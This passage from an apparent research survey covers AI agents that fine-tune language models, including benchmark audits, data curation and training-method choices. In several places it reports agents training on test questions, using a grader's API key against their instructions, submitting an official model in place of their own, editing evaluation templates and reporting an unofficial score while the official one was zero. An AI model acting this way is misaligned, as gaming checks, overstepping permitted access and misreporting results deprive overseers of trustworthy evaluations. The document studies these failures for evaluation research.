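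Most often, agents trained on the benchmark's own questions. Some put test questions into training examples they were supposed to create themselves. Others studied the grading criteria, or the questions the target model had got wrong, and produced data to match. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, which could easily happen by accident. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on function-calling questions from a public file that was labelled "train" but contained the test questions. All of these practices inflate the score, whether deliberate or not.

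Writing training data to fix observed mistakes is a less clear case. The instructions for PostTrainBench's automatic judge allow an agent to look at test questions, but Rank and colleagues list data written around specific test failures as contamination. In ordinary development, studying errors on a tuning set and collecting similar examples is good practice. Here it is a problem because the questions the agent studies also produce the final score.

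Some violations did not involve test data. After repeatedly failing to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruct model instead and stated this in its script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI key for the writing benchmark's grader, and its instructions prohibited any other use. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it could not use the key to generate training data. It then spent hours on failed training runs and, at around the seventh hour, used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

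Contamination during fine-tuning may be especially harmful. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers put five copies of test questions into the first 2 billion of 25 billion additional pretraining tokens. Scores jumped, but the gain gradually faded as pretraining continued on clean text. Fine-tuning by an agent is usually the last training a model receives, so no clean text follows to make the gain fade.

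### What audits can and cannot fix

PostTrainBench gives flagged runs the base model's score, which keeps inflated results out of its average but also discards any real improvement in those runs. If each of Opus 4.6's eight HumanEval flags belongs to a separate run, two thirds of its 12 runs on that benchmark counted as no improvement. That would help explain why it averaged only 24.7% on HumanEval while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

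The penalty is a weak deterrent. An agent whose training has failed will get roughly the base score anyway, so it loses nothing if the judge catches it cheating. Kimi K2.5 was in this position when it submitted the official model. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the benchmark, argues that agents have no meaningful reason to distinguish between improving the model and gaming the evaluation, because the correction comes only afterwards. That overstates the case, since the instructions prohibited contamination, the agents often restated the rule in their own notes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it under the same conditions. But the commentary is right that the design leaves open the easiest route to a high score.

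The judge's scope is also narrow, since its instructions do not mention misuse of keys or changes to the evaluation. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations or flag innocent runs. They have had to correct other problems separately. In March 2026, they re-ran the affected runs of five agents that had edited the template for formatting questions. Gemini 3 Pro had mentioned such a change in its final message to the user.

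Version 1.1 of the benchmark tightened the audits, and version 1.2 uses three judges and several seeds (repeat runs with different random starting points). Suppose each judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs, and two of the three must agree to flag a run. If the judges err independently, the panel misses about 10% of violations and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean runs. But language models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Extra seeds reduce the effect of luck but don't help with an agent that contaminates its data in every run.

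A firm with private data can prevent much of this by keeping the final test where the agent can't open it and restricting the grader's key so that only the grader can use it. Next month's invoices make an even safer test, because they don't exist yet when the agent trains the model. If a model scores 96% on the old test and 85% on new invoices from the same suppliers, it was probably trained on the old test invoices or very similar ones.

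### Whether stronger agents cheat more

Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and the most flagged violations. Rank and colleagues suggest from this that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit a test.

Their own results support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags, while the much weaker Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had several. The raw counts are also misleading, because Opus 4.6 was run three times on each pair of model and task, and Kimi K2.5 only once. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four benchmarks in 28 runs, which is also at least 14% if each benchmark involved a separate run.

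The later evidence is also mixed, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as agents improve. Lim and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on three benchmarks and found that these newer models either varied a lot between runs or contaminated their data. They chose Opus 4.6 for their main experiments because it was more reliable, although it was the model with the most flags in March. Some of their six runs with Fable 5 involved contamination and reward hacking, including changes to the official evaluation. In one AIME 2025 run, the agent reported 13.3% from an unofficial evaluation, while the official score was zero.

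Lim and colleagues did not set out to study cheating and give no rates for it, so their runs cannot show a trend. Flags also miss some cases, and a more capable agent may contaminate its data in ways that a judge is less likely to notice, which would make its rate look too low. The evidence does support auditing every run, whichever agent produced it.

### Honest training that fails

A run can follow every rule and still produce a poor model. In one Fable 5 run, the target model got steadily better at predicting the training examples, but the finished model solved only 2% of the full GSM8K test. The same base model had scored 12.4% on that test in another run. Predicting the training text well does not guarantee that a model can work through a problem alone and give an answer the script can read.

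Other failures are less obvious. GPT-5.2 completed 13 training runs on Qwen3-4B for GSM8K, and the model it delivered solved 46.7% of 150 problems, compared with 50.7% for the base model. The difference is only six problems, so training may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Without a baseline measured before training, the agent could have presented 46.7% as a success.

Narrow training can also damage abilities that the main test does not cover. The model uses the same weights for every task, so changes that improve one can affect the rest. For example, a model trained to process invoices may lose the ability to recognise that a document is not an invoice. It may then produce a date, an amount and an account code for a payment reminder as if the reminder were a new invoice, and the office may pay the same bill twice.

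The office can check for this with a second, smaller test of reminders, delivery notes, credit notes and invoices in other languages. It should run this test before and after training. With LoRA, the office can limit the damage by keeping the added matrices in a separate file and leaving them out when it uses the model for other work.

Real inputs also change after the test is finished. Suppose the model gets 96% of invoices right from familiar suppliers and 75% from new ones. If new suppliers send 5% of the test invoices, the score is 95%. After a merger, new suppliers might send 30% of the invoices, and accuracy would fall to about 90% even though the model had not changed. The office could predict this fall from separate scores for familiar and new suppliers, but not from a single average.

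A clerk should therefore keep checking a random sample. At 95% accuracy, 100 invoices a month will contain about five mistakes, and 12 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If that happens, either the inputs or the software has probably changed. The corrected invoices are useful for training the next version, but any used for training can't also be used to test it.

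## Finding and making the training data

Corrected invoices make good training data, but a first model needs examples before anybody has corrected its work. The accounts office can start with its old invoices and ledger. An agent on PostTrainBench has neither, so it has to find public datasets or write examples itself. The agent then decides what to discard, how to format each example and how much of each kind to include.

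### Searching for existing datasets

Public datasets are free to download and often large enough to train general skills such as arithmetic, but they may not fit a specific task. A model trained on a public collection of receipts may learn to find a total, but the collection's fields and document types will differ from the office's. Quality also varies, and the licence may be unclear.

*DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates finding data from using it. In some steps, the system looks for datasets, inspects samples and adds promising datasets to a shared pool. In others, it picks datasets from the pool, cleans and combines them, trains a model and records its score. It can read those records in later steps, so it need not repeat a failed idea.

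In one test, each system had 12 hours per task to improve Qwen3-1.7B on the seven PostTrainBench tasks. The base model averaged 8.5%, as did the model trained by DatasetResearcher, an agent built to find datasets. Claude Code reached 11.5%, Codex 18.5% and DataMaster 31.2%. Finding data without adapting it was evidently not enough. These are unweighted averages from a somewhat different evaluation, so they can't be compared with the weighted PostTrainBench scores. On GPQA, DataMaster also beat the official instruct model, but only by three questions (31.0% to 30.4%).

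Du and colleagues tested the system on ten data-science competitions, removing different parts in turn. The full system won gold medals in eight. It won seven without the search for outside data, five without the cleaning and combining steps, and two without the record of earlier attempts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that for an office that already has data, careful processing and good notes matter more than a wider search.

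### Filtering and removing overlap

An agent can keep every example it finds or only those that look most useful. Keeping everything preserves rare cases, while training on a smaller set is faster and may expose the model to fewer mistakes. If a model trained on the selected examples does no better than one trained on a random subset of the same size, the selection isn't helping.

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Kang, Li and colleagues had agents choose up to 10,000 of 665,000 image-and-text examples for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The training procedure and the eight tests were fixed. Each session allowed ten attempts, and the best one counted.

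| Training data | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Random 10,000, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| Random 10,000, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, a human-designed method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code, required to adapt published methods | 34.0 |
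| Random 100,000 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Claude Code beat the best of ten random runs by 1.2 points, which is the fair comparison because an agent's score is also the best of ten attempts. Claude Code roughly tied with LESS, a method that estimates how much each example would help on the target tests. LESS used about as much computing as ten agent attempts.

The agents mostly made small adjustments. In one session, Claude Code's first attempt balanced the sources and dropped the text-only examples, and it scored 33.06. Nearly all the later attempts changed the proportions of the sources, and the session ended at 33.74. The last two changes the agent kept added 0.11 points together. Scores for random subsets vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, so these changes may not have been improvements.

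Access to research papers did not help by itself. When the instructions required the agent to adapt a published method in every attempt, it tried a new type of strategy 67% of the time instead of 27%. In the best session, the agent scored 34.9 by choosing examples that the model predicted badly, then removing those it predicted worst because they were likely to be garbled. ICONS, another human-designed method, scored 34.5 with ten times as much data. But the sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, so an office that ran only one could easily get a lower score than the ordinary agent's.

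The agent won more clearly when it selected data for pretraining a small image-and-text model. The model trained on Claude Code's selection averaged 0.166 over 38 tasks, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 for the unfiltered data.

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used separate tests for choosing the data and for judging the result. On mathematics, the target model solved 59.7% of the final-test problems in at least one of several attempts when trained on a random subset, and between 63.7% and 65.6% when trained on data the agents chose. Average accuracy per attempt rose much less, from 43.6% to about 45%. Accuracy per attempt is the relevant measure for most office work, where the model answers once. At times, scores on the test that guided the agents kept rising while final-test scores did not.

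Filtering also has to remove test examples from the training data. Exact matching takes little compute but misses altered copies. Looser matching catches more of them but would also discard many legitimate invoices, because a supplier's invoices share most of their wording. The office avoids this problem if it has already split its invoices into training and test sets by supplier and date. For public data, Du and colleagues blocked pages related to the benchmark and removed exact copies. They audited 7,479 training examples for GPQA and found no exact or near copies of test questions.

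### Reformatting and mixing

Each training example should pair an input like those the model will receive in use with the exact output the office wants. For invoices, every example should use the same instructions, field order, date format and marker for missing values. Raw data is quicker to use, but inconsistent formats train the model to produce inconsistent output. Formatting errors typically result in a score far below what the data should make possible, sometimes even below the untrained model's score.

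*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trained Kimi K2.6, an already capable model, to repair software. The agent converted 1,500 successful repairs into training conversations, but its script left out the results of the commands. After training, the model solved 8% of 100 tasks, down from 33%. The score rose to 10% with the format fixed and different data, then to 21% after the agent switched to longer demonstrations and gentler training.

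The format was probably not the only problem. The agent also ran a control that trained on a single tiny example and barely changed the weights, and this version scored 22%. Some of the drop in score may therefore have come from chance or from how the trained model was run.

The agent must also decide which parts of an example the model should learn to reproduce. In another software test, a model trained on only the final action of each demonstration scored 39%, while two trained on more of each demonstration scored 8% and 9%. Other training settings also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone.

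Training only on task examples is simpler and uses the whole budget on the task, but mixing in general examples helps preserve skills that the task depends on. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, found that training only on agent tasks made the model worse at following the required form of interaction. Mixing general and task examples throughout training worked better than training on the general ones first. A model trained on a bad mix may still score well on the main test, so the office needs the second test of reminders and credit notes.

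### Writing examples with a stronger model

If no suitable dataset exists, a stronger model can write one. This method, called distillation, lets the agent specify the format and ask for rare cases. The risks are factual errors and thousands of examples that differ only in names and numbers.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ANDES*, describe a tool that tries to control both risks.

1. The agent divides the task into about six skills and requests 1,000 to 2,000 examples for each.
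2. The tool picks everyday scenarios from a large catalogue, favours topics that suit the skill and adds new scenarios when it has used a topic heavily.
3. A model writes a question and an answer. It then criticises the answer and either rewrites it or discards the example if repair would take too much work.
4. The tool reports repeated patterns, and the agent changes its next request accordingly.

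GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote and checked all the data. An agent using GLM-4.7 averaged 21.6% on PostTrainBench with public datasets and 33.4% with ANDES. Its score rose from 59.3% to 85.7% on function calling and from 9.7% to 31.5% on health advice. It reached only 3.9% on competition mathematics, perhaps because GPT-4o is a weak teacher for such problems.

Zhao and colleagues also note that their agent beat Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 28.6%. This comparison is less fair, because ANDES supplied text from GPT-4o, while the ordinary PostTrainBench rules prohibit agents from using the grader's key to generate data. General agents have also improved since. ANDES reached 31.9% with SmolLM3-3B as the base model. *TrainExplorer* lists 36.5% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special data tool and, judging by its reference scores, used the same base model.

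Training on more data can make a model worse. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.3% on five tests before training, 53.2% after training on 10,000 general examples and 49.6% after training on a million. With 10,000 examples that ANDES wrote for those tests, it averaged 58.9%. The whole gain came from questions based on China's university entrance exam, where the score rose by 14.3 points. The average over the other four tests fell slightly.

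An agent can also rewrite real examples instead of inventing new ones. Kang and colleagues had an agent study the target model's mistakes, find related examples and send them to another model for rewriting. After ten attempts, the average score was 34.1 with Qwen3.5-9B as the rewriter and 32.8 with Gemma3-4B. Simple template rewriting scored 32.6, so the agent's work made almost no difference with the weaker rewriter.

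A program can turn a real invoice into many training examples by changing the date and amounts and moving the fields around. The answers are certain because the program records what it put where. Training on these examples teaches the model to read new layouts, but it can't teach the model which account code the office would use for a kind of purchase the office has never made.

Licence terms may rule out some training data. Providers of commercial models commonly restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models. A private invoice reader may not count as a competing model, but terms vary by provider and change over time, so somebody should read the current ones before the agent generates any data. The same restriction can affect a public dataset if its creators produced it with a commercial model. An open model whose licence permits training on its outputs is a safer source.

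### Agents compared with fixed workflows

A fixed workflow applies the same steps to every dataset, so it is predictable and needs no search, but an agent can skip a harmful step. *LLM-AutoDP* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed workflow with an agent on Chinese medical questions and answers. The agent chose whether to clean, rewrite, generate or select examples, and in what order. It trained a small model on each candidate dataset and used the results to propose the next one, usually stopping after four or five rounds.

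On one set of medical dialogues, GPT-4 rated answers from a model trained on the agent's data above those from a model trained on raw data in 89% of cases. Against a model trained on data from a fixed workflow that applied every step, the agent's version won 50% of comparisons and lost 41%. With a different judge, the result was 40% to 39%, and on another dataset that judge scored the fixed workflow slightly higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from processing the data, rather than from the agent's choice of steps. Both judges were language models, which may rate polished prose above medical accuracy.

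Agents seem to have the largest advantage when the data is very mixed and no established method fits, as with the image captions. Where people have already designed a good method for the problem, agents roughly match it. An office could reasonably start with a standard cleaning script and let the agent try to improve on it.

Results also depend heavily on the agent and the task. Meng and colleagues gave four agents the same base model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and LoRA training service. The agents controlled the data and a few training settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote any demonstrations they requested.

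| Test | Untrained model | Worst of four agents | Best of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

Four of the 24 runs produced a model that scored lower than the untrained one. Each agent ran only once on each test, and most tests had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. The comparison included no human-designed workflow, so the table shows that agents can make useful data but not that they do it better than people.

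The agents' revisions were less impressive than the best scores suggest. The first dataset was the best in 10 of the 24 runs. The median run had between four and five valid attempts, so if the attempts had differed only by luck, the first would have been the best in about six runs. Some revisions clearly mattered, though. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5's first eight datasets gave scores of 15% or less, and its ninth gave 55%.

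### What an agent cannot find online

The web has plenty of invoices, but not this office's invoices or the entries its clerks made. The agent needs permission to read them, and the office may not want to send them to an outside provider. Huang and colleagues chose agent models that can run on local machines for this reason. Their agent works from descriptions of the processing steps and the resulting scores, without reading the records.

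Other information may not be written down. Suppose the office books taxi fares under travel, unless the trip was for a client, when the fare goes to that client's project. The agent can look for patterns in the ledger, but it can't tell whether an unusual entry reflects a rule, a favour to one department or a mistake. If the invoice doesn't name the client, the model can't work out the code, even with a perfect set of old entries. The office would have to add the missing information to each invoice.

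The agent can still help extract these conventions by grouping similar invoices that received different codes and asking a clerk to explain each group. Twenty such questions may help more than several thousand more ledger entries, because each answer can correct a whole class of examples. The laboratory could do the same with cells that its experts label differently.

### How many labels, and who should make them

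Nobody has established a standard number of labelled examples for a narrow task, and the figures in these studies vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, in one run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained the target model on 50 demonstrations and raised its score from 12% to 35%. Another run, which gave the agent more time to reason, used 149 demonstrations and reached 52%. Each demonstration was a long record of a software repair, and the two sets contained 595 and 2,681 separate replies to learn from, so 50 invoices would contain far less information. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026), which studies small models that operate desktop programs, uses 22 to 52 demonstrations per program.

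Broad skills need many more training examples. In experiments with LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on 10,000 random examples produced 37% of the gain from the full dataset, 100,000 produced 59% and 200,000 produced 63%. The invoice task is closer to a narrow skill, provided the base model can already read the documents.

The number of examples of each account code matters as well as the total. If a code appears on one invoice in 200, a random sample of 200 invoices has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. With 40 codes in use, 20 examples of each would be a better start than 800 random invoices. The office can then train on 200, 400 and 800 examples and compare the scores. If the scores are still rising at 800, more labels will probably help. If they have levelled off well below the target, the labels may be inconsistent, or the invoices may lack the necessary information.

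A stronger model can supply labels when something other than its own confidence can check them. In the more successful runs that Meng and colleagues studied, agents kept mathematics solutions whose answers agreed and software repairs that worked when run. For invoices, a program can check that the line items add up to the total. Account codes have no such check, and the earlier FiNER results suggest that relying on the model's labels for them is risky, because almost all of the gain in those results came from correct labels rather than the model's own judgement.

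None of these studies compares expert labels with model-made ones for training on the same narrow task, so the office has to make the comparison itself. It can use the laboratory's method and have two clerks independently label the same 200 invoices. If the model agrees with each clerk about as often as the clerks agree with each other, it can probably label the rest. At 95% agreement, the margin of error on 200 invoices is about three percentage points either way.

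Someone should still check whether the disagreements are scattered or concentrated in particular categories. Scattered errors do limited harm because the correct examples outnumber them. But if the stronger model always books software subscriptions as office supplies, the small model will learn to do the same, and a larger dataset will only reinforce the mistake. Clerks should label the examples in those categories themselves.

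## Choosing a training method and revising it

After preparing its data, an agent has to choose a training method and decide what to do when the score stops rising. Agents usually pick a method that works to some degree, then keep adjusting its details and rarely try a different one.

### What agents choose when left alone

PostTrainBench allows any training method. Rank and colleagues examined the training scripts from their March 2026 runs and found that every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only agents driven by Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after a round of SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Both used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. Sonnet 4.6 also once tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

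Sonnet 4.6 used more reinforcement learning (RL) than Opus 4.6 but scored lower overall, at 16.4% compared with 23.2%. Opus was also slightly ahead on AIME 2025, where RL should be useful because answers are easy to check. The comparison is rough because Sonnet had only one run per task.

Agents differed more in how many weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of cases. Kimi K2.5 often used QLoRA, which saves more memory than LoRA by storing the fixed weights at four bits each.

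These preferences look like habits. In a larger collection of PostTrainBench runs, Lim and colleagues could identify the starting method in 814. Among these, Claude Code started by training all the weights in 72% of its runs, and Codex CLI started with LoRA or a similar method in 90% of its runs. Claude Code favoured full training more than Codex CLI did on every pairing of benchmark and base model. The two scaffolds run different models, so the habit could come from the scaffold or the model.

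### When examples are enough

SFT works well if good answers exist and the target model can already do most of what the task requires. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% on PostTrainBench just by teaching base models to follow instructions and answer in the right form. They think getting close to the official models' 51.1% will probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or something new.

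That forecast is for the average over seven tests, and SFT can go further on some of them. In one of Lim and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-1.7B solved 102 or 103 of HumanEval's 164 problems after SFT alone, compared with 109 for the official instruct model. But on AIME 2025, repeated rounds of SFT often left the same base model at zero.

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable check and a target model that succeeds at least occasionally. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

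advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces a success in only 8% of groups, while one that succeeds 20% of the time does so in 83%. A short round of SFT beforehand can therefore help a great deal by teaching a base model to answer in a format the checking program can read.

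Distillation is useful when the target model cannot do the task and a stronger model can, but correct demonstrations may still teach poor habits. In *AutoMaster* (2026), an agent decides how the stronger model should work and which of its attempts to train on. Models trained this way did better than models trained on the stronger model's ordinary successes, even with the same tasks and number of examples per task. For invoices, the agent could have the stronger model add up the line items before it gives the total, so that the target model learns to do the same.

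The accounts office has the right answers in its ledger, so SFT is the natural method to start with. If the model kept misreading amounts, RL could help because a program can check them, but it would probably add little for account codes.

### Time and computing within a run

Many agents stopped long before PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex on its medium reasoning setting took 53 minutes on average. Within each scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher, although this may be because better agents find more to do.

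Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored about 10–12% overall, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The researchers gave up on 20-hour trials because agents often finished in under ten hours.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 13.8% to 17.8% on its high reasoning setting, with 2.8 times as many tokens, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max's fell from 19.7% to 17.2%, with nearly twice as many. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer record overflowed the model's context more often, forcing the scaffold to compress it and lose details.

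In the runs Lim and colleagues timed in detail, GPT-5.2 worked on Qwen3-1.7B for 28.4 hours in total. Training took 62% of that time, evaluation 13%, inspection and debugging 10%, and data processing less than 4%. Data processing took so little time partly because processing text is quick, but the low share also suggests that the agent could have done more work on its examples. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 spent 88% of the run on training and got no reliable gain. In another AIME run, Claude Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time finding out why training was slow, which left 83 minutes for training and evaluation.

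### Carrying out a strategy and changing it

A final score does not show whether an agent chose a poor method or used a good one badly. Lim and colleagues distinguish strategy from execution. They define a strategy as a training algorithm, a type of data source (existing, self-generated or mixed) and a sequence of training stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate, formatting and bug fixes, is execution.

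Let V(s, x) be the score from strategy s with execution details x. V\*(s) is the best score that strategy s can reach, and V\* is the best score any strategy can reach. If a run τ starts with strategy s₁, never leaves it and reaches a best score of V(τ), its shortfall is:

V\* − V(τ) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(τ)]

V\* − V\*(s₁) is the loss from the choice of strategy, and V\*(s₁) − V(τ) is the loss from imperfect execution. Suppose the best possible invoice model would get 95% right, SFT on the old ledger could reach 88% at most, and the agent's model gets 85%. Seven of the ten points lost are due to the strategy, so the agent can't recover them by adjusting the learning rate. In practice nobody knows V\*, so the formula defines the two losses without giving a way to measure them.

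Lim and colleagues applied this distinction to 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, which cover 20 combinations of model and scaffold. Scripts and a language model labelled each training experiment, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They describe the agents as reliable executors because average scores rose above the base models' on all seven benchmarks. But only 900 of the runs started training, so the description applies mainly to the agents in those runs.

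The agents changed strategy between one training experiment and the next in 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). They changed the algorithm 35 times, the type of data source 38 times and the training stages once.

| Scaffold | Pairs of experiments | Strategy changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,203 | 54 | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 943 | 15 | 1.6% |
| OpenCode | 1,411 | 5 | 0.4% |

Agents usually kept their strategy even when it was plainly failing. On AIME 2025, scores mostly stayed near zero, yet Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6% of pairs. The other scaffolds did so in far fewer.

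The 2.1% figure probably understates how often agents revise their data. Lim and colleagues could identify the data source in fewer than half of the relevant experiments, so they may have missed some changes. Their definition also counts a move from one public dataset to another as execution, even though a new dataset can make a large difference, as Claude Sonnet 5's ninth one for AIME did. The figure therefore shows only that agents rarely change the kind of training they do.

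Changing the method doesn't always help either. Lim and colleagues examined the 16 runs in which an agent changed its algorithm. In one, DPO after SFT raised the target model's win rate on the writing benchmark from about 8% to 16.7%. In another, the same change lowered an outside measure of writing quality from 0.539 to 0.478. Of the 35 algorithm changes, 15 were returns to SFT.

### Trying to make an agent switch

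To find out why agents stay with one strategy, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three aids. A journal recorded its plans, results and lessons. A skill library held advice condensed from 908 documents about training software. A separate evaluator agent examined each trained version on request, explained its errors and suggested improvements. In each run, Claude Code had ten hours on four A800 GPUs to train Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column also includes AIME 2025, where a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

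| Setting | GSM8K | HumanEval | Gap closed over three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 64.7% | 32.0% | 48.6% |
| All three aids | 77.3% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Without the journal | 74.5% | 50.2% | 65.5% |
| Without the skill library | 73.1% | 54.5% | 66.6% |
| Without the evaluator | 68.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |

The evaluator mattered most, perhaps because it turned long logs into a short list of faults. Some of the improvement may come from extra computing, since the aided agent used roughly 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came early; on GSM8K, the second half of the token budget, about 11 million tokens, added only 2.1 points.

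The aids improved execution but did not lead the agent to change strategy. Lim and colleagues tracked the evaluator's suggestions in one run per benchmark. The agent adopted all 22 that fitted its current strategy and none of the 21 that called for a different one. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning (RL) in 11 of 14 rounds, and the journal contained a note that SFT had stopped helping. The agent wrote RL scripts but never ran them, and trained 14 versions with SFT.

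The count of 21 somewhat overstates the evidence because it counts repeated suggestions separately. More than half were the same advice in the same HumanEval run. That advice may also have been wrong, because the run had already come close to the official model's score and RL had little left to gain.

Lim and colleagues then tried giving the agent human guidance at the start. For AIME 2025, the agent proposed SFT, and a reviewer told it to spend most of the time on RL. The agent checked the base model, found that it could already answer in the required format, and skipped SFT. The target model reached its best score within the first few training runs. Most later versions scored zero, but the agent neither restored the best version nor reconsidered RL. It could evidently carry out a strategy someone else had chosen, but it also kept to that strategy when results got worse.

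Guidance in the middle of a run worked better. The researchers took one completed run per benchmark, returned to an intermediate version of the target model and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. In another branch from that point, they only asked it to reconsider its strategy. All branches had the same time left.

| Branch | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
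| Agent's original continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Instruction to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Instruction to switch to a named method | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The largest gain was 17.44 points, on GSM8K. The agent kept SFT in all three cases after the general instruction to reconsider. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out an alternative strategy once somebody has chosen it, but do not themselves decide to reopen the choice.

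That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The researchers picked the branching point and the alternative after they had seen how each run ended, so their instruction also gave the agent knowledge it didn't have. The GSM8K run had gone unusually badly. Other runs with the same aids averaged 77.3%, and even the plain agent averaged 64.7%, so the switch brought a poor run up to an ordinary result. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen switch can rescue a stalled run, but it doesn't show that RL beats SFT that has gone well.

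All these interventions used Opus 4.6, one small target model and three benchmarks, with a single branching point on each benchmark. Newer agents may behave differently, but two other agents showed the same habit. In separate runs, all 64 of GPT-5.2's completed training jobs and all 24 of GLM-5.2's used some form of SFT. GLM-5.2 did start training on the target model's own correct answers, which counts as a change of data source.

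Lim and colleagues propose that the scaffold should require the agent to choose explicitly between continuing and switching after each evaluation. A general reminder had no effect, so an office would do better to name the alternatives in advance. For example, if two new versions in a row fail to beat the best one by more than the tuning set's margin of error, the agent should keep the best version and spend the remaining time first on a different source of examples, then on RL for the amounts.

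### Reinforcement learning pipelines built by agents

RL is harder to set up than SFT, and an RL run can finish without an error message and still produce a useless model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes Agent² RL-Bench, a benchmark from the same year in which agents must design, write, debug and run an RL pipeline within a fixed workspace and budget.

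The branches in Lim and colleagues' experiment include three working pipelines that Opus 4.6 built after it was told to switch. For GSM8K, it used the official training problems and rewarded answers with a matching final number. For HumanEval, it had the target model write solutions to a separate set of programming exercises, trained the model on those that ran correctly, and then continued with GRPO, using unit tests as the reward. For AIME 2025, it completed 150 training steps in about three and a half hours.

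Building the pipeline was easier than keeping it stable. In another AIME run, the agent had to abort three attempts in a row while adjusting a setting that controls how varied the target model's answers remain. It then noted that only one value worked. Anyone running such a pipeline on a new task should expect to spend part of the budget on failed attempts like these.

With more time and several agents, RL can become one step in a longer process. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 104 hours. They combined SFT on public reasoning data, RL that one agent had modified, merging of each other's models, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own selected outputs. The resulting model reached the level of the official instruct model. The methods were all known, but the agents moved between them, so agents don't always get locked into one. The run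 lasted over ten times PostTrainBench's time limit, and it doesn't show how much of the result came from the extra time and how much from using several agents.

### Scaffolds made for training work

A general coding scaffold gives the agent a command line and leaves it to organise the experiments. Several research groups have built scaffolds with more structure. Some mainly help the agent get each step right, while others also control what it tries next.

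*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent written procedures and scripts for each stage. Before training, the agent must inspect the real evaluation script and check that its examples match the required format. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) must start with a small trial run. After each evaluation, the agent reads 15 randomly chosen answers and attributes the main failures to the data, the training or the way the model runs. It then records the experiment and sets a measurable goal for the next one.

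These rules prevent ordinary mistakes. Without the evaluation procedures, the share of failed evaluation commands rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. But they also fix part of the strategy in advance. SFT must train all the weights, and the agent may use RL only if recent results support it.

FT-Agent takes a similar approach. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining planning, error feedback, execution checks and a record of trials. FT-Agent's developers tested it on FT-Dojo, a collection of fine-tuning tasks.

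TREX puts more emphasis on the choice of the next experiment. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, describe a system in which one agent plans experiments and another carries them out. The system stores the experiments as a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier plan. To choose which plan to revise, it computes:

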